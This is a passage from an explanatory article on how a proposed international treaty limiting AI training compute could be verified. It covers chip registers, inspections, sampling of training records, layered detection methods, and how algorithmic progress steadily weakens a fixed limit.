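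MIRI believes these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but concedes that the political will does not exist and that further advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. The agreement would also require much more than avoiding the disasters both governments now fear. A leader who expects to control superintelligence would see the halt as giving up an enormous advantage, and would be tempted to cheat.

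### How inspectors would check a limit

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, the memory they need and the machines that print them, so a treaty body could record each chip at the factory and track it through every sale. Chips already in use are harder to trace because owners have resold or smuggled some of them, and China has its own manufacturers. Even a register that missed only 1% of 10 million chips would leave 100,000 unaccounted for. If those were H100s running together, they could reach MIRI's limit in about seven hours.

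The number of chips that a cheater needs depends on the limit and on how long it is prepared to wait.

| Training limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in six months | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

*Calculated by assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.*

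Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal the largest of these sites, which would need as much power as a small city, but they would almost certainly miss 160 chips in an ordinary building. A strict limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but this makes it much harder to enforce. MIRI's limit depends on a nearly complete register, so a threshold as low as 16 chips makes sense. A cluster that small would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

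Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, compare the serial numbers with the register and look for undeclared cables or equipment. They could stay permanently, as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Both sides would worry about spies, since the buildings would hold very valuable software.

The hardest step is checking what the chips are doing. One method would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires constant communication among thousands of chips, while answering customers' questions does not. That distinction has become less reliable because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers to practice problems, which closely resembles serving customers.

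In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training that chips perform. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the whole run. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches to see whether the record produced the same snapshots. If 1% of a developer's records were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The inspectors could repeat the training on a sealed computer that both governments had examined and that would report only whether the results matched. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk worked similarly, since it could identify a missile without revealing its design.

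Random sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent methods. They identify six, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 5% of the time, provided that one trick could not defeat several at once. The INF inspectors could begin with tape measures and scales, but Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology for their methods does not exist yet and that nobody has tested the rest against a determined state.

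### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Even perfect inspections would not keep a fixed limit on training computation effective for long. Epoch AI has estimated that improved algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations could produce after one year a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 operations at the start, and after two years one that would have taken 9 × 10^24.

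| Scale of model at the start | Years until the limit allows it, with a threefold yearly gain | With a 1.5-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 × 10^25 (roughly GPT-4) | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10^26 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 10^27 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

*Calculated for a fixed limit of 10^24 operations.*

The parties could keep the limit equally strict by cutting it by two-thirds every year, but cheating would then become easier. Reaching 10^24 operations in six months takes about 160 H100s. A year later, 53 could train an equally capable model. After about two years 16 would be enough, and MIRI's draft would not require their owner to register that few. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, eventually including ones that a university department could afford.

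This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as hardware. Doing so could more than double the life of the limit, as the 1.5-fold column shows. A limit on training would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat by itself, because researchers test many of their ideas on large numbers of chips, and some improvements bring large gains only in large models. But AI systems that were already capable researchers could keep finding improvements. A ban on research also has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because a small team can work on algorithms in secret and there may be nothing for an inspector to count.

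The limit would therefore have to change regularly, which is difficult under most treaties. The Montreal Protocol is unusual in that a two-thirds majority of its members can tighten controls on a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. They used this procedure several times as the science improved and substitutes became cheaper. A compute treaty could work the same way, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted. If each insisted on a veto, either could block changes to the limit and wait for better algorithms to make it ineffective.
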